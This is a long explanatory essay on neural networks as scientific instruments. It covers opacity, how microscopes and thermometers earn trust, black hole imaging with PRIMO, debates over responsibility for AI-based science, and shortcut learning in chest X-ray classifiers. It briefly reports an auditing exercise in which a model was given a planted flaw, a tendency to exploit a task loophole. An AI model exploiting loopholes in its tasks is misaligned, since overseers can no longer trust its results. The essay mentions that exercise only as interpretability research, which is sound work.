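# Neural networks as scientific instruments: opacity, trust and what can be learned by looking inside them

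## What makes a neural network opaque, and how instruments earn trust

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Scientists use such networks much as they use other instruments. They put in a measurement, such as an X-ray image or a DNA sequence, and get a reading, such as the probability of a disease or the activity of a gene. The readings are often good, but nobody, including the people who built the network, can explain in full how it produces them. Philosophers of science call this opacity, and they disagree about whether it should stop scientists from trusting the results. Researchers in a field called interpretability study what happens inside trained networks. Advocates of the field expect it to help people find errors and judge when to trust an output, and to give scientists new hypotheses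 about the world.

### How a network learns

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, so that the output of one layer becomes the input of the next, but they do not choose the weights.

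A network's weights are set by training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training for the common case where each example comes with its right answer, such as a photograph of an animal with the animal's name. The network starts with initial weights and produces an answer for each example. A loss function measures how far those answers are from the right ones. The learning algorithm, called gradient descent, then repeatedly shifts each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each step changes a weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. The researchers then run the network on a test set of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they accept it. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

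This procedure doesn't require anyone to know which properties of a photograph make it a photograph of a cow. Gradient descent can use any pattern in the examples that lowers the loss.

### Full access without understanding

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much a person can get from reading the weights. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, two inner neurons and one output:

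- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output y is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when exactly one is on, and 0 when both are on, so the network computes "one or the other but not both". The inner neuron h₂ also has a meaning, since it is active only when both inputs are on. The weights do not determine whether the inputs stand for light switches or for the truth of two sentences, so a person has to supply that interpretation.

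This kind of reading fails with a network of useful size. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls neural networks "structurally transparent" because anyone can look up every weight and operation in the code. But there are millions or even trillions of weights in deeply nested functions, so nobody can go through every case. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts these networks with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). An ordinary program does something because somebody wrote an instruction for it, whereas neural networks are, in a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah, "grown more than they are built".

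A network can also solve a problem in a way that no person would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as people do. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, in 2023. This was a toy task with a known right answer for every input.

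The usual definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter for whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind simulations whose steps are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce. Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy. If a company published its secret weights, the method would still be opaque if people could not follow or survey its steps from input to output.

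Before a weather simulation runs, people have written down equations for air and heat, and they know what each quantity stands for. Nobody writes anything comparable for the inner layers of a neural network, so people can be ignorant of two further things, how the network learned and what it learned. Stein and Raidl call ignorance of the learning process *learning opacity* and trace it to three properties of training: the result depends on the initial weights, each update feeds into the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the particular training data. They suspect that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. They use the term *prediction opacity* for not knowing which patterns in the world the trained network encodes.

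Researchers can reduce learning opacity without reducing prediction opacity, and vice versa. A theorist might explain why training settles down quickly without knowing what patterns the network picked up. A biologist who knows nothing about training can delete one property from the data, see the accuracy collapse, and conclude that the network was relying on it. Stein and Raidl do expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity, because training produces the network whose predictions need explaining. But for somebody who wants to use a network to study cells or stars, what it learned is usually more pressing than how it learned it.

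### How ordinary instruments earn trust

Most people who rely on an instrument could not explain how it works, and as Humphreys points out, philosophers have long argued over whether they need to. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes* (1983), approached the question by looking at what biologists do. Distrust of the microscope was once sensible. Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not have one in his laboratory in 1800 because the lenses of the time smeared and coloured everything. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were arguing over whether certain globules were part of living matter or were produced by the instrument, and it turned out that the instrument produced them.

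Hacking gives several reasons why biologists now believe what they see through microscopes, and the theory of the device plays only a small part. Theory matters a good deal in designing a new kind of microscope, but less in believing its pictures. In his most telling case, the theory was wrong. Users of the field emission microscope, which made images of large molecules, first thought they were seeing something like shadows. The accepted explanation later changed to diffraction, a wave effect quite different from shadows, but people still regarded the pictures as correct.

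Intervention gives a stronger reason to trust an instrument. A biologist can push a fine glass needle through the wall of a cell, inject fluid into one part, and watch this happen under the microscope. When the image matches what the biologist is doing, it becomes hard to believe that the part is an artifact of the optics.

Another reason to trust an instrument is that it agrees with a very different one, which Hacking illustrates from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope showed small dots in blood platelets, called dense bodies, which could have been artifacts of the electron beam. The researchers fixed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them. They then prepared the slices with the most striking patterns for a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that the specimen re-emits. The same dots appeared in the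 same arrangement in the same lettered squares. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false dots. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer had expected to show that the dots were artifacts, but he changed his mind after five minutes with the finished pictures. Nobody yet knew what the dots were, but the researchers didn't need to know that to conclude that they were real.

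Hacking's answer doesn't cover a laboratory that has only one kind of apparatus and no way to intervene, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* rates it as correct but incomplete. Such a laboratory can check that its apparatus reproduces known phenomena. Hacking's lettered grid partly serves as this kind of check, because its makers draw it large in ink and then shrink it, so everyone knows what a decent microscope should show. Metrologists call the systematic version calibration. According to Tal's *Calibration* (2017), it establishes a reliable relation between an instrument's final states and features of the objects it measures. For classifiers, the word has a narrower meaning, the match between stated confidence and how often the classifier is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of a thousand patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease,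 about 800 of them have it. Below, "calibration" has this narrower meaning, and "checking against standards" refers to the kind done with instruments such as thermometers.

### A thermometer and a classifier side by side

An alcohol thermometer is one instrument, and a neural network that gives each tissue image a cancer score between 0 and 1 is another.

The thermometer works because alcohol expands as it warms, so it climbs the tube. This theory did not have to be deep. As *Measurement and Measurement Theory* recounts, Fahrenheit made his mercury thermometer long before physicists established the conservation of energy, although building good thermometers does rely on some theory of heat. For the classifier, we have a theory of how gradient descent lowers a loss, and we know the arithmetic exactly, but we lack a comparable explanation of which property of the tissue pushes the score up.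 In Nguyen's view, testing in AI substitutes for prior understanding, whereas testing in aeronautics builds on it.

A great deal therefore depends on the testing. According to an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, calibrating a thermometer requires a public temperature scale and reliable ways to produce some of the temperatures on it, so that somebody can match marks on the glass to them. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?* explains that the international scale is based on fixed points that physicists measured with gas thermometers. For the classifier, a test set takes the place of the fixed points. A common measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

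Suppose the test set has three images with cancer, which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without, which score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each cancer image with each cancer-free one gives six pairs. The cancer images at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than both cancer-free images, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.2. The classifier therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all five scores would change every stated probability but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because AUROC depends only on their order, so a good AUROC is no evidence of good calibration. AUROC also depends on who is in the test set. Unlike the melting point of pure ice, which is the same in every laboratory at the same pressure, an AUROC measured on one hospital's images may not hold at another.

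The thermometer's working range follows from its theory. Alcohol freezes at about −114 °C and boils at about 78 °C at ordinary pressure, so the maker can predict roughly where the thermometer will stop working. A classifier's range is the set of conditions that its training and test data cover. A *distribution shift* occurs when the data in use differ from these, which can happen with a new scanner, a different stain or a different mix of patients. Nguyen cites the well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Grass is a shortcut here, a signal that predicts the right answer in the training photographs but isn't what the network was meant to detect. According to Nguyen, no universally robust method exists for telling when an input lies outside the training data. The network may also fail without any visible sign, since the tissue classifier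 will still produce a number between 0 and 1 when given a photograph of a shoe.

Anyone with the files can change an image or a single neuron in the classifier and see how the score changes, with more control than any biologist has over a cell. These experiments, like pasting a cow onto a beach, show what the network depends on. But they don't change the tissue itself, whereas Hacking's needle went into the cell. The equivalent for the tissue classifier would be to change the tissue and see whether the score changes with it, as one tests a thermometer by warming its bulb in the hand.

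Neural networks differ most from conventional instruments in how much agreement between devices supports their results. Thermometers based on mercury, electrical resistance and gas pressure respond to heat in different ways, so a shared error would be surprising. Ten networks trained on the same images could all agree because they learned the same shortcut. Hacking's argument from coincidence fails for them because their shared training data could explain their agreement even if they were wrong. Restoring the argument requires evidence about the phenomenon that comes from neither the network nor its training data, such as a chemical test on the same tissue.

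### Attribution and learned features

Above all, the classifier lacks an explanation of what drives its readings, and interpretability research tries to supply one. One family of methods tries to explain a single decision. An *attribution* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the network's output. The simplest method is to blank out a part and measure how much the output changes. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part.

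The two-input network above shows both the use and the limits of this. With x₁ on and x₂ off, the output is 1, and switching x₁ off lowers it to 0, so x₁ gets a contribution of +1. With both inputs on, the output is 0, and switching x₁ off raises it to 1, so x₁ gets −1. Both figures are correct, but each describes only one case, so neither reveals the rule "one or the other but not both". In an image, attribution has the further limit that it marks only a place. If it highlights a patch of tissue, the network may be responding to the shape of the cells there or to the colour of the stain.

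The other family looks for *learned features*. A learned feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that responds to some property of the input, as h₂ responds to both inputs being on. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons of image networks, and Amodei describes a car-detecting neuron that responded to wheels below the body. Most neurons are less specific, and many respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons, often with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Testing matters because a label that fits the inputs that activate a feature most strongly may be wrong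 about the rest.

### What understanding is supposed to bring

The case for all this work rests on three benefits, and both Sharkey and colleagues and Amodei claim all three. They are advocates, and Amodei's company hopes to profit from the methods. Sharkey and colleagues concede that by 2025 the field had produced few tools that make the most advanced AI systems safer in the real world, and that developers still mostly tested and debugged their systems without looking inside.

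*Finding errors.* Sharkey and colleagues argue that an auditor who can probe a network directly is more likely to find rare but serious errors than one who only watches its behaviour. Amodei reports an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, which is encouraging, but only some of them made good use of interpretability tools, so the experiment does not settle whether ordinary testing would have done as well. The teams also knew there was a flaw to find, which helps in a search.

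*Knowing when to trust an output.* Amodei argues that people keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Better interpretability could limit the possible errors. Sharkey and colleagues expect it to help ordinary users as well. For example, a display of the internal features behind a chatbot's answer might let a user spot a mistake. But the benefit to users also depends on how people react to the display. Even if it is accurate, they may simply trust a system more once it shows them reasons.

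*Drawing new hypotheses.* Sharkey and colleagues reason that if a network outperforms every human-designed tool for a scientific problem, it probably represents something about the world that nobody knows yet, and scientists could learn it by studying the network. Training a network on data and then examining it to see what it found is called microscope AI. One of their examples is a 2023 study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

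Good performance doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn about the world from a network. The network may use a shortcut that reflects only how somebody collected the data, or it may combine thousands of faint signals into a computation that has, as Nguyen puts it, no succinct description a human could take in. Even if researchers obtain a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what the model computes, they have learned about the model and still have to check whether cells or planets behave the same way. Similarly, it was unclear whether the dots in the first electron micrographs were really in the platelets until somebody looked at the same slices with a different kind of microscope.

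## Black hole imaging: can a method be trusted without being understood?

The dots in the blood platelets became believable once a second microscope showed them too. But scientists often want to use an instrument where no second one can reach, and there it seems to matter much more whether anyone understands the first. The argument that opacity makes neural networks untrustworthy starts from this situation:

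1. To trust an output, a scientist needs grounds for thinking that it tracks its target under the conditions in which she is using the method.
2. Accuracy on a test set gives her such grounds only for cases like those in the test set.
3. Scientists use instruments, and trust their readings, in cases unlike those they have tested.
4. A theory of the device normally fills this gap, as the theory of how alcohol expands does for a thermometer.
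5. Nobody has such a theory for a trained neural network.

The argument concludes that scientists have no grounds for trusting a network beyond the tested cases. This doesn't strictly follow from the premise that a theory *normally* provides such grounds, because something else might provide them for networks. The argument needs the stronger claim that only a theory could provide them, and most of the philosophers who resist the conclusion reject that claim.

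Premise 2 is harder to reject. The philosopher Eamon Duede defends it in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022) by pointing out that training often yields many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave very differently in use. For example, the two-input network from the previous section outputs h₁ − 2h₂, which computes "one or the other but not both". If a second network outputs h₁ − h₂ instead, it computes "one or the other or both". Both networks get a perfect score if the data never include a case with both inputs on, but they disagree on that case. In a large network, nobody could spot the difference by reading the weights. Duede adds that in many fields rare events are so varied that even a big test set will miss many of them.

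Black hole imaging is a hard test for the argument because astronomers can't visit or manipulate a black hole, and they have only one instrument that can resolve the finest details.

### Many pictures from the same data

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) collaboration links radio telescopes around the world so that together they resolve about as much detail as a single dish the size of the Earth. In 2019 it published the first image of a black hole's shadow, using data from 2017. That black hole, M87\*, lies at the centre of the galaxy M87. In 2022 the collaboration published an image of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy.

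The array doesn't record a picture. Each pair of telescopes measures a value of the Fourier transform of the source, which describes a picture as a sum of waves:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

Here I is the brightness at each point of the sky, and u and v depend on the distance and direction between the two telescopes. If astronomers knew V for every u and v, they could calculate the image exactly. With so few telescopes, they are missing most of the values, and the ones they have are noisy, so very different images fit the data, as the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

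A strip of sky with only three points, of brightness a, b and c, shows the problem. Suppose astronomers have measured the total, a + b + c = 6, and the difference between the ends, a − c = 0. Then (1, 4, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 3) all fit the data. The first is a bright spot, the second is a uniform glow, and the third is a slice through a ring with a dark middle.

Getting a single picture requires an added assumption. A preference for smooth images, for example, selects (2, 2, 2). For its 2019 and 2022 images, the EHT used similarly general assumptions, such as that brightness is never negative and that the source is compact. Even modest assumptions like these can be wrong. Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* that simulations of black holes predict steep jumps in brightness, which fit badly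 with a preference for smoothness.

As a safeguard, the EHT ran several imaging methods with many different settings and compared the results. Most of the images showed a ring, for both black holes. The positions of the bright spots on the ring changed with the method and the settings, so the collaboration treated them as artifacts.

### What machine learning adds

This way of working is slow. The EHT published its image from the 2018 data in 2024, and results from the 2021 data in 2025. It now observes for about a week a year, but a planned extension would observe for about three months a year and later all year round. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but according to Doboszewski and Elder, the collaboration had not yet used it in its official imaging papers as of July 2026.

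Some of the proposals use neural networks. R2D2, built for a different radio array, uses a series of networks, each of which improves the previous picture using the part of the data that picture doesn't explain. People can inspect the intermediate pictures, but not how each network made its changes. In α-DPI, a network proposes values for features such as the diameter of the ring, and a second step weighs each proposal by how well it fits the telescope data. This step can discount a bad proposal even if nobody knows why the network made it.

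The best-known proposal, PRIMO, uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, instead of a deep network. Its developers applied the analysis to 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes surrounded by hot, magnetised gas. This gave them a set of basic images that reproduce the snapshots when added together in different proportions. PRIMO then searches for the proportions that best match the telescope data. Each basic image contains both broad shapes and fine detail, so matching the broad shapes also determines the fine detail. In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023), the same team applied the method to the 2017 data and got a picture about twice as sharp as the original.

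In the three-point strip, the extra detail comes from the simulations. Suppose the middle of every simulated strip is half as bright as each end. Together with the two measurements, this leaves only one possible picture, (2.4, 1.2, 2.4). If the real strip is (1, 4, 1), that picture is wrong even though it fits both measurements perfectly. Checking the fit can't reveal the mistake, because the measurements don't determine how bright the middle is relative to the ends.

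### When an opaque method is good enough

Doboszewski and Elder don't require that anyone understand how a method reaches its results. They set four conditions on the way scientists use it:

- *Varied training data.* The data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, including ones that scientists don't expect.
- *Tracking of bias.* Scientists should study the biases that their choices may introduce, and keep doing so for as long as they use the method.
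- *Benchmarks.* They should first test the method in territory that they have already explored by other means.
- *Agreement.* Its results should match those of independent methods or lines of evidence.

They hold that the first three are enough in explored territory, but that new territory also requires the fourth. Much of the EHT's future work would be in explored territory, because the EHT would be observing the same two black holes at about the same resolution as before. Here they in effect deny premise 3, because the new cases resemble ones astronomers have already analysed. For new territory, they deny that only a theory of the device can fill the gap, because agreement between independent methods can fill it too.

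Their model of good practice is a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive, which Kruk and colleagues published in 2022. More than 11,000 volunteers had found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and the researchers trained a network on the volunteers' classifications. The network picked out 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers themselves confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because people can recognise one themselves. The check was worthwhile, since nearly a third of the finds remained unconfirmed. But checking the flagged images reveals only false finds, not trails that the network missed.

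A study from cosmology shows what can go wrong. In 2022 Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used about a million simulated galaxies to train a model that estimates how much matter a universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. Its estimates were within about 10 percent of the true value. But models trained on galaxies from either family of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. Because the network was opaque, nobody could easily tell which difference between the families caused the failure.

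Doboszewski and Elder use this case to argue for varied training data, but it also raises a problem for their condition about benchmarks. To tell whether new data fall within the range already explored, astronomers have to know which differences affect the network's output, and the network's opacity hides this. Two sets of galaxies can look equally familiar to an astronomer but differ in ways that greatly change the output. Doboszewski and Elder's best answer is that astronomers can rerun the older methods on selected observations, especially when the new method gives a surprising result. This is a good answer as long as the older methods can still analyze those observations.

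Other methods can't check the fine detail in PRIMO's picture, because it lies beyond the resolution of the array. The developers tested PRIMO in other ways. After training on simulations with one value for the black hole's spin, it could still reconstruct simulated images with different spins. It also worked when they replaced the simulated black holes with random blobs, though it then needed a larger number of basic images. These are good signs, but they come from tests where the developers already knew the right answer. The developers also took the mass of M87\* partly from the EHT's earlier analysis of the same data, so agreement between the new picture and the old one is weaker evidence than it seems.

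Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should treat claims about the fine detail as reliable. They have no such objection to a second version of the picture, which Medeiros and colleagues blurred to the array's ordinary resolution. The developers defend the sharper version by arguing that, in the simulations, the physics ties fine structure to broad structure. If the simulations are right about this, the detail could well be right too. This defence relies on a theory of the black hole rather than a theory of the device.

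### The simulations of Sagittarius A\*

Doboszewski and Elder worry more about opacity in these simulations than in the machine learning. For Sagittarius A\*, the EHT drew up eleven constraints, observed facts that a correct model should reproduce. Nine concern things like the source's size, shape and brightness, and two concern how much it varies over time. None of the standard models satisfied all eleven. Even without the two constraints on variability, only two models passed in every version of the analysis. Six models with less standard assumptions passed everything at first, but each failed at least one constraint when the collaboration analysed longer simulation runs.

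Doboszewski and Elder argue that the simulations are opaque because nobody can tell what causes their failures. The physics may be incomplete, one of the constraints may rest on a wrong measurement, or the computation may be too crude. Failing a test doesn't by itself make a model opaque, since a one-line equation can fail one too. But although astronomers wrote every equation in the simulations, they can't trace how a given assumption leads to a given failure. They are also using Sagittarius A\* to test the simulations while using the simulations to interpret Sagittarius A\*. M87\* is easier because a clear class of models reproduces the observations.

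The EHT collaboration made its own pictures of Sagittarius A\* without the simulations, so they don't have this problem. A picture from PRIMO, or from a network trained on the same simulations, could have it, because the training data might contain nothing like the real source, as in the strip where the real brightnesses were (1, 4, 1).

A mistake in a simulation distorts any single picture just as much whether the simulation is transparent or opaque. But opacity makes the mistake harder to repair, because astronomers don't know which assumption to change or which other results the mistake has affected.

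### Reliability without insight

Doboszewski and Elder see their position as continuous with computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed for computer simulations. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs. For example, people are entitled to trust their memory of this morning's breakfast even if they have no idea how memory works. Durán and Formanek accept that people can't access or survey every step of a large simulation. They look for the justification in four other places:

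- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether the result survives changes to the model
- the track record of similar simulations, including the failures
- the knowledge of experts

So Durán and Formanek also hold that something other than a theory of the device can fill the gap. Their account convincingly describes how scientists treat opaque computer methods, but it is less helpful where no independent check exists, as with the fine detail around M87\*. Astronomers have no measurements at that scale, so they can't validate the result. Changing the settings won't expose an error that all the simulations share. The method's track record covers only broader features and simulated black holes. Experts may find the picture plausible, but they learned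 what to expect partly from the same simulations.

The remaining source, verification, gives some reason to trust a simulation because physicists have independent reasons to believe its equations. A neural network doesn't start with such equations. Programmers can verify that it multiplies and adds correctly, but the doubt is about whether its results are accurate. Durán and Formanek say that their account extends to other uses of computers only if the right methods for establishing reliability are available. They show that opacity alone doesn't rule out justified trust, but their four sources don't justify trust in this case.

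### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on networks. He asks what kind of justification they could have and considers the familiar kinds.

Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron knocks others loose, and the resulting avalanche produces a detectable charge. People don't always need a theory to trust such instruments. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified things, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. The astronomers needed good reason to think that a steady causal process connected the instrument to what they were looking at. So for this kind of instrument, Duede's examples count against premise 4.

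But a network's reliability depends on the function it has learned, not on a physical process of this kind. The computer's circuits are reliable enough, but they only carry out the calculation. The camera and the training images do connect the network to the world, but we can't tell from that whether the learned function will keep giving right answers for new images, in the way that mercury keeps expanding when it warms up.

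Other instruments, such as simulations, work by carrying out a procedure. Duede thinks that to trust such an instrument, we have to know which principles the procedure uses and when they apply. A simulation can meet this standard even if it has too many steps for anyone to check, because people know the equations and the numerical methods. For a network, we know the arithmetic but not the rules it implements. Duede wrote this in 2022, when interpretability methods mostly explained single outputs. Researchers who look for learned features are looking for more general explanations.

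A physicist can believe a mathematician's theorem without following the proof, because the mathematician has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the work. This is acceptable only because somebody has gone through the proof. We can't trust a network in the same way, because nobody can examine its reasons for its outputs, even if we grant that it has reasons. Attribution methods leave people to guess at them, which is not how scientists assess a colleague's argument.

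Duede concludes that trust in networks must rest on a new kind of justification, which might come from experimenting on them as scientists experiment on nature. The idea is attractive but is still mostly a research programme. It does not yet give astronomers grounds for believing a network's output about something that no other method can detect.

In separate work, Duede offers a more practical solution, which concerns the part of premise 3 about trusting the readings. Scientists can use an output they have no grounds to trust if they use it only to decide what to investigate next. Philosophers call this the context of discovery and contrast it with the context of justification, where scientists defend a claim as true. Mathematicians, for example, have used a network to arrive at a conjecture about knots and then proved it without the network. The network's opacity does no harm here because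 the justification for the result comes entirely from the proof.

This reply also works best for the fine detail around M87\*. Doboszewski and Elder suggest that such detail might have value as a prediction of what future telescopes will show. Until one of those telescopes tests the prediction, scientists can't build on it as they would on a measurement.

### Who answers for the result?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, agrees with Duede about discovery but doubts that reliability is enough for justification, however well scientists have established it.

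She starts from a view many philosophers share about how scientists depend on each other. No member of a large team can check everything the others contribute, so each has to trust that the others were careful and honest. Such trust is more than the reliance we place on an instrument, which can disappoint us by breaking but can't betray us as a person can. Scientists don't trust blindly, since they have training, peer review and shared procedures to keep each other careful and honest.

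Instruments fit into this picture as long as somebody understands them and takes responsibility for them. A biologist who doesn't know how an electron microscope works is trusting the people who built it. Koskinen argues that nobody, not even the developers, has the relevant understanding of a deep network, so a biologist who uses one has nobody to trust. She denies none of the premises of the argument above, but she adds a requirement to premise 1. Besides grounds for thinking that the output is right, we need a person who can vouch for the process. She thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they leave this person out.

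One way to meet the demand is to treat the scientist and the network as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Koskinen thinks this works only if the scientist can notice when something goes wrong. In 2018 Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. A scientist will notice if the network calls a seagull a toaster, but could miss an equally serious mistake that looks plausible.

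Peters (2024) argues in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen's standard is too high. Much of the AI used in science, he says, consists of simple models that people can understand, such as linear regression or decision trees, so premise 5 doesn't apply to them. For opaque networks, he distinguishes two ideas of taking responsibility. One requires a person to fully understand how the system works inside; the other requires only that she can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

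Peters argues that only the second idea makes sense. The parents of a three-year-old don't understand everything going on in the child's brain, but they are responsible for the damage the child does. Scientists don't fully understand how their own minds reach conclusions either. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for any scientific claim. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody can answer for a system nobody understands.

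He is right that responsibility doesn't require full understanding, but the example of the child doesn't show whether we should believe a network's output. Parents who pay for a broken window take responsibility for it, but that gives nobody a reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. The comparison with scientists' minds has a similar weakness because, as Koskinen points out, a scientist can justify a claim with evidence that others can examine, however she came to think of it. Peters replies that a second program can likewise produce reasons for a network's output after the fact. But such reasons at best explain the model, whereas the scientist's evidence is about the phenomenon.

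Koskinen and Peters still disagree. In a second paper in 2024, Koskinen denied both that developers can be epistemically responsible for what goes on inside an opaque system and that explanation methods can provide public reasons for its outputs. Peters defended both claims in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) and added that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science without AI.

PRIMO comes close to meeting Koskinen's demand, because its developers know how it works and can answer for every choice they made. Yet nobody knows whether the fine detail in its images is real. Peters's weaker idea of responsibility faces the same difficulty, since it would require the developers to make sure that the method is reliable at a scale where they have nothing to compare its results with.

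## Chest X-rays: finding classifiers that had learned the wrong signal

Doctors can usually check a diagnosis, whereas astronomers can't yet check the fine detail around M87\*. A laboratory test can show whether a patient has a virus, and researchers can test a network on X-rays from hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Medical imaging is therefore good for testing the first benefit claimed for interpretability, that people who examine a network find errors they would otherwise miss. Researchers did find serious errors in networks that classify chest X-rays, but it is less clear how much looking inside the networks helped.

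### A network that could recognise hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled the hospital's X-rays counted a case as pneumonia even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

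A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, it also scored lower on each source alone than on the two combined, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's.

AUROC measures how often a classifier ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from the NIH. In about 73 percent of pairs, therefore, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right without using anything in the lungs. In another 25 percent of pairs, both images come from the same source, and the rule is right half the time on average. It gets the remaining 2 percent wrong.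 That adds up to an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

A network can only use the rule if it can identify an image's source, so the researchers trained another network to do that. It correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps showed that it relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But the tokens weren't essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

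Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks exploit this by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from the same sources | AUROC in Indiana |
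|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the networks did on hospitals they had trained on, and they did best in Indiana when the source did not predict the diagnosis. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the source as a shortcut. The researchers reached this conclusion by comparing scores on different groups of patients and changing the training data, without looking inside a pneumonia network.

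### Letters, arrows and shoulders

In 2020, researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 in chest images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether such systems detected the disease. The numbers below are from their October 2020 preprint.

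Many developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and the rest from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement in their Dataset I. It combined 112,120 NIH images, none of them showing COVID-19, with 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients, that other researchers had gathered from scientific articles and websites. In a dataset like this, almost any systematic difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same region.

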